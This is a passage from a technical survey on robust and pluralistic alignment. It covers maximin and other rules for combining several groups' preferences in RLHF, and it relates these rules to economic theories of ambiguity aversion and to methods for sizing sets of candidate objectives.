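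Evidence can rule out a guess about what someone wants, but it can't remove a person from a list of stakeholders. The list shrinks only if one person's preferences change to match another's or the designer drops someone.

An AI is also unsure what each person on the list wants. A cautious AI can take the lowest plausible score for each person and then choose the option whose lowest such score is highest. But this makes people look worse off when the AI knows little about them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) gives an error bound for separately fitted group rewards that shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons from the group. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons has a bound about ten times as wide as one based on all the data. Collecting more data from that group can therefore change the AI's choice even if nobody's preferences change.

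### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin over groups to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a result about the single reward model that developers normally fit.

Suppose 80% of annotators choose answer A over answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times out of ten. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of the time, so the standard model scores A about 1.05 above B. If the model were fitted to each group separately, it would score A 2.20 above B for the majority and 2.20 below B for the minority. The pooled score is therefore off by 1.15 for the majority and by 3.24 for the minority, whose preferred answer it ranks second.

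Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of a group's ideal policy by at least a constant times ε × (1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. They call this an impossibility result, but any single policy must fall short for at least one group if the groups have different ideal policies. The theorem is a reason to fit separate rewards, but it doesn't settle whether to combine them by maximin or by averaging.

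To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's choices. It then refits each model to its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In a test with two groups, it sorted every annotator correctly within four rounds. However, the designer chose the number of groups, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators.

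The policy then maximises

min over groups u of [ average reward under ru ] − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group counts as worst off. At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The method averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, so a group may dislike some answers if it likes other answers enough to make up for them.

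In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Larger tests used a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

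| Test and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Much of the minority's loss comes from the single reward model itself. In the first test, its accuracy on group B's comparisons was 70% when the groups were the same size, but 42%, worse than guessing, when group A was ten times as large.

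For group A, the majority, training on a single reward did not beat MaxMin-RLHF by more than about one percentage point in any mixture that Chakraborty and colleagues tried. But they used only 50 test prompts, so chance alone could typically shift a win rate by about 7 points. They also describe learning the groups from evenly split annotators, so the fairest comparison is the equal-groups column, where the minority's advantage is between 2 and 8 points.

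### A cheaper method

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and a new round of reinforcement learning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, instead train one policy for each objective and combine the finished policies. The combined policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

π1^λ1 × π2^λ2 × … × πn^λn,

where the weights λ add up to 1. The method searches for the weights an opponent would choose in the earlier game, those that make the best achievable weighted score as low as possible.

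The test objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, which are qualities that different groups of people might value, not stakeholders themselves. With β at 0.5, the combined policy beat the reference model on all three, with win rates from 53.1% to 57.1%, while MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate was 46.1%, on helpfulness. With β at 0.1, both made answers less helpful than the reference model's, with lowest win rates of 46.3% for the combined policy and 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF. An AI that had to avoid any loss relative to the reference model would have rejected both and kept that model unchanged.

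### Small and hidden groups

A group on the list can still get little protection if the AI has few comparisons from it. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% to bring the groups near parity. Their own method uses all the comparisons to learn features that the groups share, then learns how much each group values each feature.

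They compared the two methods in a version of the film-review test where both groups liked short reviews but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. With a minority of 1%, the minority's average score was 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 under the new method. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81. On school maths problems, where the minority wanted detailed explanations, the new method scored 0.29 and MaxMin-RLHF 0.14 when the minority was 5%. When it was 20%, MaxMin-RLHF scored slightly higher, 0.30 to 0.27. Borrowing data from the majority therefore seems most useful when the minority supplies very little.

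Sometimes nobody knows which groups exist. Suppose half of all comparisons favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might be indifferent, or half the people might always want A and the other half always B. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method in a family that covers most practical ones can reliably estimate from such data how much people's preferences vary. Pairs of comparisons from the same person solve this problem. If each person judges A against B twice, their two answers will match half the time if everyone is indifferent, and every time if people are split into two groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a proposal to let people give richer answers than a choice between two options.

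### Different answers for different groups

Much of the conflict between groups disappears if the AI can treat them differently. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the user's group in the prompt and trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The method minimises the worst group's training loss, which measures how poorly the policy predicts that group's choices. Groups with a high loss get more weight in later training steps.

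Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the worst group's loss and narrowed the gap between groups. They acknowledge that maximin may be too conservative and lower average performance, so they include a setting that balances worst-group performance against average performance.

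A group can have a high loss without being badly served. If its members choose between two answers with equal probability, no policy can get the loss below about 0.69. For a group that makes the same choice 90% of the time, the minimum is about 0.33. The method can therefore keep giving weight to the unpredictable group even when its loss can't be reduced further, much as the maximin search in the maze experiments kept choosing mazes that the mouse couldn't solve.

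*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this by comparing each group's average welfare under the trained policy with the most it could get from a fixed policy, which uses one set of answer probabilities for everyone. The group's *distortion* is its average welfare under its best fixed policy divided by its average welfare under the trained policy. A distortion of 1.08 means the best fixed policy would give the group 8% more welfare.

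The method handles overlapping groups, such as women, pensioners and Londoners, without learning separately for every combination. It needs only one comparison per user, but the number of users it needs grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that gives everyone the same mix. Every group had lower distortion than under the standard method.

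Separate answers work for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's, but a city with one empty plot can't build a park for some residents and a workshop for others.

### One objector, many copies

Suppose u1 to u4 are four people, and the AI must choose Bold, Careful or Nothing for all of them. Maximin still picks Nothing because of person 4, although under Careful person 4 would lose only 1 point and the others would gain 6 in total.

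Longer lists make such vetoes more likely. If a change has an independent 1% chance of harming each person, the chance that it harms nobody is about 37% for 100 people and 0.004% for 1,000. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that if welfare can't be negative, one person with a welfare of 0 makes the minimum 0, regardless of everyone else's welfare.

Adding people with the same preferences as someone already on the list can change the average but not the minimum. If each person counts equally, maximizing the average selects Bold for the original list, Careful if two people have person 4's preferences, and Nothing if seven do. Maximin selects Nothing whether one person or a thousand have those preferences, and it would still select Nothing if a million people like person 1 joined the list.

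Giving person 1 a larger weight wouldn't help them under maximin either. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited budget for collecting feedback, using a family of welfare measures with a parameter ρ. At ρ = 1, the measure is a weighted sum, and suitable weights can give a chosen group priority. When ρ is far enough below zero, the best division is the maximin one, with or without the weights.

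Maximin can also reward exaggeration. Subtracting 20 from every score under u1 makes maximin pick Bold, so person 1 can get their favourite policy by claiming to be 20 points worse off whatever the AI does. Setting everyone's score for Nothing to 0 prevents this, but anyone can then block a change by claiming it would hurt them slightly.

### Putting people on one scale

Maximin over people requires judging whether one person is worse off than another. Suppose person 4 moves away and a new policy, Gentle, gives each of the other three people 1.5 points. Careful gives them 3, 2 and 1, so maximin picks Gentle. If the designer triples person 3's scale, the scores become 3, 2 and 3 under Careful and 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5 under Gentle, so maximin picks Careful.

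Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward function gives lower scores than all the others to every answer, maximin largely ignores the others. They list several adjustments that researchers use to prevent this. Some subtract each reward function's lowest score. Others subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues themselves subtract

β × ln(average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers),

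where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Another common choice is to give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1.

The table applies these adjustments to the original four people. It assumes a reference policy that picks Bold, Careful and Nothing equally often, and it leaves out lotteries and the KL penalty.

| Adjustment to each person's scores | Bold's lowest | Careful's lowest | Nothing's lowest | Maximin picks |
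|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Nothing to 0 | −6 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Subtract the lowest score | 0 | 2 | 0 | Careful |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Careful |
| Subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation | −1.40 | −0.32 | −1.22 | Careful |
| Subtract the logarithmic term, β = 1 | −5.22 | −5.90 | −8.90 | Bold |

With the last adjustment, maximin picks Bold when β is small, because the logarithmic term is then close to each person's highest score. Subtracting the highest score itself turns maximin into minimax regret, which also picks Bold. When β is large, the term is close to the average score, and at β = 10 maximin picks Careful.

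Only the third and fourth adjustments remove differences in units, and they do so by assuming that everyone has about the same amount at stake. Someone choosing between two fonts and someone choosing between two cancer treatments would both get a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons may not show how strongly people feel, so a designer has to judge what is at stake for each person from other evidence, such as their health or income.

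### Who is on the list

The designer's choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of rule. The table uses the same four people, and each group's score is the average of its members' scores.

| Groups | Bold's lowest | Careful's lowest | Nothing's lowest | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate people | −6 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Persons 1 and 3; persons 2 and 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | Careful |
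| Everyone together | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | Bold |

Merging people into one stakeholder can't lower the best guaranteed gain, but it hides the people who lose. Research on language models often uses very large groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies 29 papers by whose views they use. Some papers have more than one label, and of the 38 labels, 17 are for countries, 14 for subgroups and 7 for whole populations. A country's average can hide a minority, just as pooled data can.

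The choice of annotators has a similar effect. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied who rated the answers and how the researchers combined conflicting ratings, and both changes affected the trained model's behaviour.

Future people can't rate anything, and Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, worries that pooling the preferences of existing people could let them dictate to future people. Adding future people to the list is difficult because the AI's choices may affect who will exist. If the AI takes the minimum over whoever exists under each policy, it will reject a policy that adds one person whose life is good but slightly worse than the current worst, and it will favour a policy under which the worst-off people are never born.

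Eckersley reviews proofs that every complete ranking of populations has at least one consequence that most people find unacceptable. One such consequence is that no number of very happy lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from slightly above zero to slightly below it. Maximin has this consequence whenever that person is the worst off. Eckersley recommends letting the AI treat some comparisons as uncertain. When it faces one, it might do nothing, ask a human or look for a clearly better option.

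The problem of scale is especially serious for animals. If the AI compares levels of welfare and the list includes a battery hen, the hen may be worst off under almost every policy, so the AI would spend its efforts on hens. If the AI instead measures changes from the status quo, including the hen only rules out policies that make her life worse. Either way, a human has to estimate her scores.

Some people want others to be worse off. If person 5 wants whatever is worst for person 2, the list contains an objective and its reverse, and no policy can improve on the baseline for both. Harsanyi, who faced the same problem when averaging people's preferences, excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A broader rule would exclude all preferences about other people's lives, but a similar rule for animals would exclude the wishes of people who object to cruelty to hens. Either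 rule gives the designer the power to disregard what people on the list want.

### Weaker protection for the worst-off

*Leximin*, which Sen suggested as a refinement of maximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. If person 4 were indifferent among all three policies, Careful and Nothing would tie under maximin, and Careful would win under leximin. Leximin doesn't remove a veto, because with person 4's actual preferences, Careful's lowest score is below Nothing's.

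With a baseline of entitlements, the designer counts only losses of things people have a right to. Suppose Careful lowers person 4's score by a point because it stops them using a neighbour's land without permission. Under the baseline that loss doesn't count, so person 4 scores 0 under Careful and 1 under Nothing. Careful and Nothing then have the same lowest score, and leximin picks Careful. The dispute is then about what each person is entitled to, which may be easier for courts and legislatures to settle than how much each person suffers.

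The AI can also maximise the total while giving everyone at least a minimum score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that this works like maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Suppose everyone's average score must be at least −2 and the AI can use lotteries. The best lottery picks Bold with probability 1/5 and Careful with probability 4/5, which leaves person 4 at exactly −2. Raising person 4's weight from 1 to 1.2 makes Bold and Careful equally good, so this lottery also maximises the weighted sum. With a minimum of 0, the AI must pick Nothing again.

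*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes a rule that scores each option by the average of people's scores minus α times their standard deviation. With the four people counted equally, it picks Bold if α is below about 0.05, Careful up to about 0.85 and Nothing above that. No single person has an automatic veto, but a gain for someone who is already well off can lower an option's score because it increases the spread.

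Bargaining theory offers a way to choose a policy without comparing people's scales. The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the policy with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the designer multiplies one person's scale by 100, every policy's product rises a hundredfold and the choice stays the same. Without person 4, the product is 6 for Careful (3 × 2 × 1) and about 3.4 for Gentle, so the AI picks Careful whatever the units. The number of people who share a preference also affects the choice. With two more people like person 3, Careful's product is still 6 but Gentle's is about 7.6, so the AI picks Gentle.

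*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) recommends the Nash rule for combining fairness and efficiency. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) finds that learning a policy from several groups' comparisons has the same statistical error rate under the Nash rule, averaging and maximin, so a designer can choose between them on ethical grounds. But the Nash rule requires everybody to gain, so if Nothing is what happens without an agreement, person 4 can still block both Bold and Careful.

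## How economics and robust control choose the size of a set

Every method of building a candidate set leaves its size partly to the designer, who has to pick a tolerance, a probability level or a correlation. Economists have faced a similar choice since the 1960s, when studying people who know what they want but don't know the chances of getting it. Here a *model* is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a cautious person judges each option by its average result under the worst model in a set. Engineers use a similar rule in robust control, the design of controllers that work even when their description of the machine is somewhat wrong.

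The mathematics is the same for a set of models as for a set of objectives, because each model gives every policy an average score. But the models share one utility function, so their scores have the same zero point and unit.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many of the people he asked would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No set of probabilities for the three colours explains both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both of the second pair of bets.

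A set of models does explain them. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

But the two choices show little about the size of the set, because a person who thinks the chance of black is between 30% and 36% would make the same choices.

Ellsberg didn't think people should look only at the worst case, because that would ignore their evidence about which models are more likely. In his rule, an option's score is

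ρ × (average result under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest average result under any reasonable model),

where ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to taking the worst case over a smaller set, in which every model has moved a fraction ρ of the way towards the best estimate. If the best estimate for black is 1/3, the range from 0 to 2/3 shrinks to between 1/12 and 7/12 when ρ is 1/4, and to between 1/4 and 5/12 when ρ is 3/4. Ellsberg expected confidence to rise as people saw more draws.

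He also noticed that the rule often favours the status quo, because people usually feel surer about the results of what they already do. He added that this confidence may come from overlooking some dangers.

### Sets inferred from choices

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the pure worst-case rule from axioms, which are conditions on a person's choices. One axiom, *certainty independence*, requires a person who prefers option f to option g to also prefer a coin toss between f and a fixed prize to a coin toss between g and the same prize. Another, *uncertainty aversion*, requires a person who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a half share in a bet on red and a half share in a bet on black together pay the same amount whichever colour comes out, so the mixture removes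 the uncertainty.

These axioms and some more ordinary conditions, such as being able to rank any two options, all hold exactly when the person acts as if maximising the lowest average utility over some set of models. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the person's choices determine a single closed, convex set, unless the person is indifferent between all options.

This theorem doesn't determine how large a designer should make the set. If two people are shown an urn of unknown contents, one may consider every share of red balls from 0 to 100% while the other considers only 45% to 55%, and both satisfy all the axioms. Also, a small set inferred from a person's choices could mean that they have good evidence or that they don't mind lacking it.

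A designer could still use the theorem by asking the people responsible for an AI which gambles they would let it take. If they would accept an action that gains 1 point under u1 and loses up to 10 under u4, but nothing riskier, they are acting as if the chance of u4 could be as high as 1 in 11. But this only works if they already know how cautious they want to be.

### Two kinds of inertia

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, applied a worst-case rule to an investor who starts with none of an uncertain asset. For example, the asset might pay 1 or 0, and the investor might think the chance that it pays 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Buying at price p has a worst-case average gain of 0.4 − p, so the investor buys below 0.4. Selling short, which means taking p now and later paying whatever the asset pays, has a worst-case average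 gain of p − 0.6, so the investor sells above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the investor does neither. An investor with a single estimate of 0.5 would buy below 0.5 and sell above it.

The width of the no-trade range depends directly on the size of the set. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, repeat an example in which an asset pays 1 or 3. The investor believes the chance that it pays 3 is between 0.4 and 0.7, and neither buys nor sells at prices from 1.8 to 2.4. The width of that range, 0.6, is the width of the set (0.3) times the difference between the two payments (2). *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) builds the set around a reference distribution and finds a no-trade range whose edges depend on the mean and standard deviation of the asset's payoff under that distribution.

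*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, drops the assumption that a person can rank any two options. One option is better than another only if its average result is higher under every model in the set. If its average is higher under some models and lower under others, the person has no preference between the two. Bewley separately assumes inertia, meaning that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer. He argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it.

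For an investor who owns none of the asset, the two theories give the same no-trade range. They differ for an investor who already owns one unit and can sell it for 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, which favours certainty, the investor sells, because 0.5 for certain is better than a worst-case average of 0.4. Under Bewley's rule, which favours whatever the person has now, the investor keeps it, because selling would be a loss if the asset's chance of paying is 0.6.

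This can matter a lot in insurance. Suppose a homeowner has no dislike of risk itself and may lose 100, with a chance somewhere between 1% and 3%. Under the worst-case rule, the homeowner will pay up to 3 for full cover. Under Bewley's rule, a homeowner who starts without insurance will buy it only if it costs less than 1. Bewley suggests that this inertia may explain why markets for many kinds of insurance don't exist.

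For a finite list of models, Bewley's test for leaving the status quo is whether an option has a positive guaranteed gain, meaning that it does better than the status quo under every model. The test doesn't determine which option to take when several pass. Suppose option A gains 1 under the first model and 3 under the second, while option B gains 3 and 1. A person offered A first accepts it and then turns down B, because B is worse than A under the second model. A person offered B first keeps B. Every accepted change is an improvement under every model, so a series of offers can't leave the person worse off than at the start under any of them. But an AI that resets its baseline after each change can end up with different options depending on the order in which they appear.

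Guarding against wrong models doesn't always mean doing less. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, found that an investor who guards against them may put a larger share of their wealth into risky assets than an ordinary risk-averse investor would. With two risky assets, the investor holds more of one and less of the other than the ordinary investor would.

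### Sizing the set by what data could detect

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, offer a more direct way to choose the size. In their book *Robustness* (2008), they surround a reference model with a ball of other models, using KL divergence to measure distance. They ask whether the data could easily distinguish the worst model in the ball from the reference. If not, a decision-maker has reason to guard against the worst model, because it fits past data about as well as the reference does.

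An economist picks a trial size for the ball and works out the worst-case model. The economist then simulates samples as long as the real data, half from the reference model and half from the worst-case model, and classifies each sample as coming from whichever model makes it more likely. The *detection-error probability* is the share of samples classified wrongly. It is 50% if the models are indistinguishable and close to 0 if they are easy to tell apart. The economist enlarges the ball if this probability is above a chosen level, such as 10%, and shrinks it if the probability is lower.

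The simplest case has two normal distributions, both with a variance of 1, whose means differ by δ. The statistician has n independent observations and picks the model whose mean is nearer to the sample average. This average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the guess is wrong if it falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, a distance of δ/2 from the true mean. So

detection error = Φ(−δ√n / 2),

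where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. For an error of 10%, δ√n/2 must be 1.28, so δ = 2.56/√n.

| Detection error | Gap with 100 observations | Gap with 400 | Gap with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.329 | 0.164 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.256 | 0.128 | 0.026 |
| 20% | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.017 |

Four times as much data halves the radius of the set. Suppose an investor measures gains in standard deviations and finds an average gain of 0.2 over 100 periods. At the 10% level, the set runs from −0.056 to 0.456. The investment loses money in the worst case, so the investor stays out. If the average is still 0.2 after 400 periods, the set runs from 0.072 to 0.328, and the investor buys.

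The choice of 10% is still a judgement, though an error rate is easier to understand than a KL divergence. A lower rate gives a larger set, because it admits models that the data could distinguish more easily. With the two means, the size of the set doesn't depend on whether the investor is betting a few dollars or risking ruin.

A ball based on KL divergence can also leave out a model that would be hard to rule out from the data. Suppose the reference model treats a disaster as impossible, and another model gives it a chance of 1 in 1,000 in each period but otherwise agrees with the reference. A statistician using 100 periods of data to tell which model is correct would guess wrong about 45% of the time. But the second model's divergence from the reference is infinite, so no ball contains it, however large. An economist who wants to guard against the disaster has to give it some probability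 in the reference model.

### Dropping models as evidence arrives

Collecting more evidence doesn't necessarily shrink a set of beliefs. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and a person starts with 99 beliefs, each assigning probability 1 to a different number of red balls from 1 to 99. The person then sees 1,000 balls drawn with replacement. Updating doesn't change a belief that already assigns probability 1 to one number, so if the person updates all 99 beliefs and discards none, the set is as wide as it was at the start.

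Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Learning under Ambiguity* (2007), avoid this by dropping theories that fit the data badly. At each point, the person divides the likelihood of the data under each theory by their likelihood under the best-fitting theory, and leaves a theory out of the current set if this ratio is below a threshold α. They then update the remaining theories in the usual way.

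In the example with normal distributions, if each theory is a single possible mean, this rule keeps every mean within √(2·ln(1/α)/n) of the sample average. If α is 0.1, the radius is 0.215 with 100 observations and 0.107 with 400, so it shrinks at the same rate as Hansen and Sargent's. The person still has to choose α. A value near 1 keeps only theories that fit almost as well as the best one, and lowering it toward 0 eventually keeps nearly everything.

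Epstein and Schneider also allow that some features of the environment may vary between observations in ways the person can't learn. The set may then stop shrinking before it reaches a single model. For instance, if a person draws each ball from a different urn, they may not be able to tell what is in the next urn even after many draws.

### When every model on the list is wrong

Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and Fabio Maccheroni, deal with a different worry in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). A person may have a list of models, each with a good scientific rationale, and suspect that none is exactly right. In one version of their rule, an option's score is

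min over all models p of [ average result under p + λ × (KL divergence of p from the nearest model on the list) ].

The worst case can now be a model that isn't on the list, but λ adds more to a model's score the further that model is from the list, so distant models are less likely to be the worst case. A large λ means the person trusts the list, and as λ grows without limit the rule becomes maximin over the list.

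Suppose the investor's list has two models of the asset that pays 1 or 0, and they put its chance of paying 1 at 0.4 and 0.6. If the investor fully trusts the list, they won't trade one unit at prices between 0.4 and 0.6. This range widens to between 0.39 and 0.61 if λ is 10, and to between 0.29 and 0.71 if λ is 1. For a very small fraction of a unit, the range is again close to 0.4 to 0.6, because a wrong list would then do little harm.

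This separates two choices that a single radius combines. The list contains the models the person takes seriously, and λ sets how far to guard against errors in all of them. A designer could treat a short list of objectives the same way, but would need a measure of distance between objectives, such as the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, to determine how far an unlisted objective is from the list.

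### Objections to worst-case models

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims accepted that a worst-case calculation can draw attention to possibilities worth examining, but opposed using it as a substitute for probabilities. He worried that economists would guard against small errors that are easy to handle mathematically and neglect larger uncertainties. A ball of models around a poor reference model may not include any that are close to the truth.

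Another common objection is that the worst-case model depends on what the person wants. The same person acts as if black balls are rare when betting on black, and as if yellow balls are rare when betting on yellow. Ellsberg recognised this and replied that such a person is conservative, not pessimistic. They don't expect the worst, but give it more weight than their best estimate would. Hansen and Sargent regard the worst-case model as a tool for finding a robust policy, and use detection errors to exclude models that the data make implausible. Excluding them answers the objection that the worst case is absurd, but doesn't help if the data aren't informative about the most important uncertainty.

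Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices can reverse their preferences when they receive information. Suppose a person has bet on "black or yellow", will learn whether the ball is yellow, and may then switch to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is now at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0, so the person switches. Yet before the draw, the person preferred "black or yellow", which guaranteed a 2/3 chance of winning.

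Switching whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to betting on "red or yellow" from the start, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning. Someone who foresees the switch and judges bets by their lowest average payment would therefore pay up to a third of the $100 prize not to hear a free and truthful announcement.

Knox (2002), whose investor learns from past returns, also gave special attention to whether preferences stay consistent after new data. One solution, which Epstein and Schneider proposed in 2003, is to enlarge the set until the conflict disappears. The larger set combines every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. One combination has only red balls, so "black or yellow" now has a worst case of 0. The person prefers "red or yellow" throughout, but only by guarding against an urn they know to be impossible. Taking the minimum at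 every step adds impossible combinations to a set of objectives in the same way.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people who can foresee their own changes of mind can plan for them. On this view, a person who avoids information is trying to avoid a later choice they now think is bad, rather than the knowledge itself. An engineer can often go further and fix the AI's policy in advance. The AI can then ignore the announcement, so free information can't lower its guaranteed result. But after the announcement, the AI must keep to a plan it would reject if it chose again using its updated set.

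Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler defend sets of models because they think beliefs need reasons. A single probability makes a person's choices consistent, but consistency doesn't make the number reasonable if the person has no evidence for it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people who avoid the unknown urn in Ellsberg's experiment are misapplying a sensible habit of being wary of such bets, since in ordinary life whoever offers one may know what is in the urn. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, designers shouldn't copy this caution, at least for uncertainties that don't come from an opponent.

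### From models to objectives

Ellsberg's rule is a compromise between averaging the objectives and taking their minimum. In the earlier example with four objectives, Bold has a weighted average of 6.58 and a minimum of −6, Careful has 2.39 and −1, and the option Nothing has 0 for both.

| Confidence ρ in the posterior weights | The AI picks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | Nothing |
| 0.30 to 0.54 | Careful |
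| Above 0.55 | Bold |

At ρ = 0.5, every objective keeps at least half its posterior weight, and the other half of the total weight can go to whichever objective the action does worst on. The weight on u4 can rise from 3% to 51.5% but not to 100%, so u4 no longer has a veto. A designer who is unsure of the posterior can therefore set limits on each objective's weight without having to decide whether to delete the objective.

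Hansen and Sargent's method also works with human choices in place of economic data. Suppose a person repeatedly picks one of two options and makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with α = 1. Objective A favours the first option by d, and objective B favours the second by d. If d is 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time, and seven choices are enough to bring the detection error below 10%. If d is 0.1, it takes about 660 choices.

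Two objectives that differ little in everyday choices can also differ greatly elsewhere. They may differ by 0.1 in the choices an AI has observed and by 1,000 in a situation it hasn't seen. By contrast, the investor's data measure the average gain itself, so a gap too small to detect has only a small effect on earnings per period.

Some differences between objectives never affect the observed choices, so a detection test can't find them. For example, the test can't set an objective's zero point, so the designer still needs a baseline. It also can't separate two of Alice's candidate objectives that differ only over lava, because her maps show only grass and dirt. The detection error between those two stays at 50% however many demonstrations she gives the robot.

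## The price of a safety margin

When the data can't separate two objectives, the designer has to decide how much to give up for protection. If the set contains the right objective with probability b, then with probability at least b, the chosen policy's true score is at least its lowest score over the set. The table shows what the designer gives up for this protection in the example with Bold, Careful and Nothing. "Chance of harm" is the posterior probability that the policy does worse than doing nothing.

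| Level | Probability in the set | Maximin picks | Lowest score over the set | Average score | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | Bold | 4 | 6.58 | 15% |
| 95% | 97% | Careful | 1 | 2.39 | 3% |
| 99% | 100% | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Removing the last of the harm gives up the most benefit per point of harm avoided. Averaged over the posterior, Bold does 0.42 points of harm and Careful does 0.03. Moving from Bold to Careful gives up 4.58 points of average benefit to avoid 0.39 points of harm, or about 12 points of benefit per point of harm. Moving from Careful to Nothing gives up 2.42 points of benefit to avoid the remaining 0.03 points of harm, or about 81 per point. A designer might still accept that tradeoff if the harm were permanent or fell on people who never agreed to the risk.

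The loss also grows in jumps as the level rises. Raising the level from 50% to 84% adds u2 to the set and loses nothing, because the AI picks Bold either way. Raising it from 96% to 98% adds u4 and loses 2.39 points. Which objectives are in the set matters more than how many there are. If u3 and u4 swapped weights, the 95% set would still hold three objectives and 97% of the probability, but it would include u4 in place of u3, and the AI would pick Nothing.

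Designers can therefore work out what the AI would do at each level before they choose one. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) recommends this approach for uncertain models. Varying the size of the set produces a range of nearly optimal trade-offs between performance and robustness, and the designer picks one. The example has only three trade-offs, and most people would find it easier to choose between Careful and Nothing than between levels of 95% and 99%.

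### A budget for worst cases

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), found a way to keep most of the protection at a fraction of the cost when a plan depends on many uncertain numbers. Each number lies within a known range around an estimate. An older method assumes that every number takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead assume that at most Γ of the n numbers do, and plan for whichever Γ would hurt most. They call Γ the *budget of uncertainty*. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that the result is worse than the plan allows for is at most

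e^(−Γ² / 2n).

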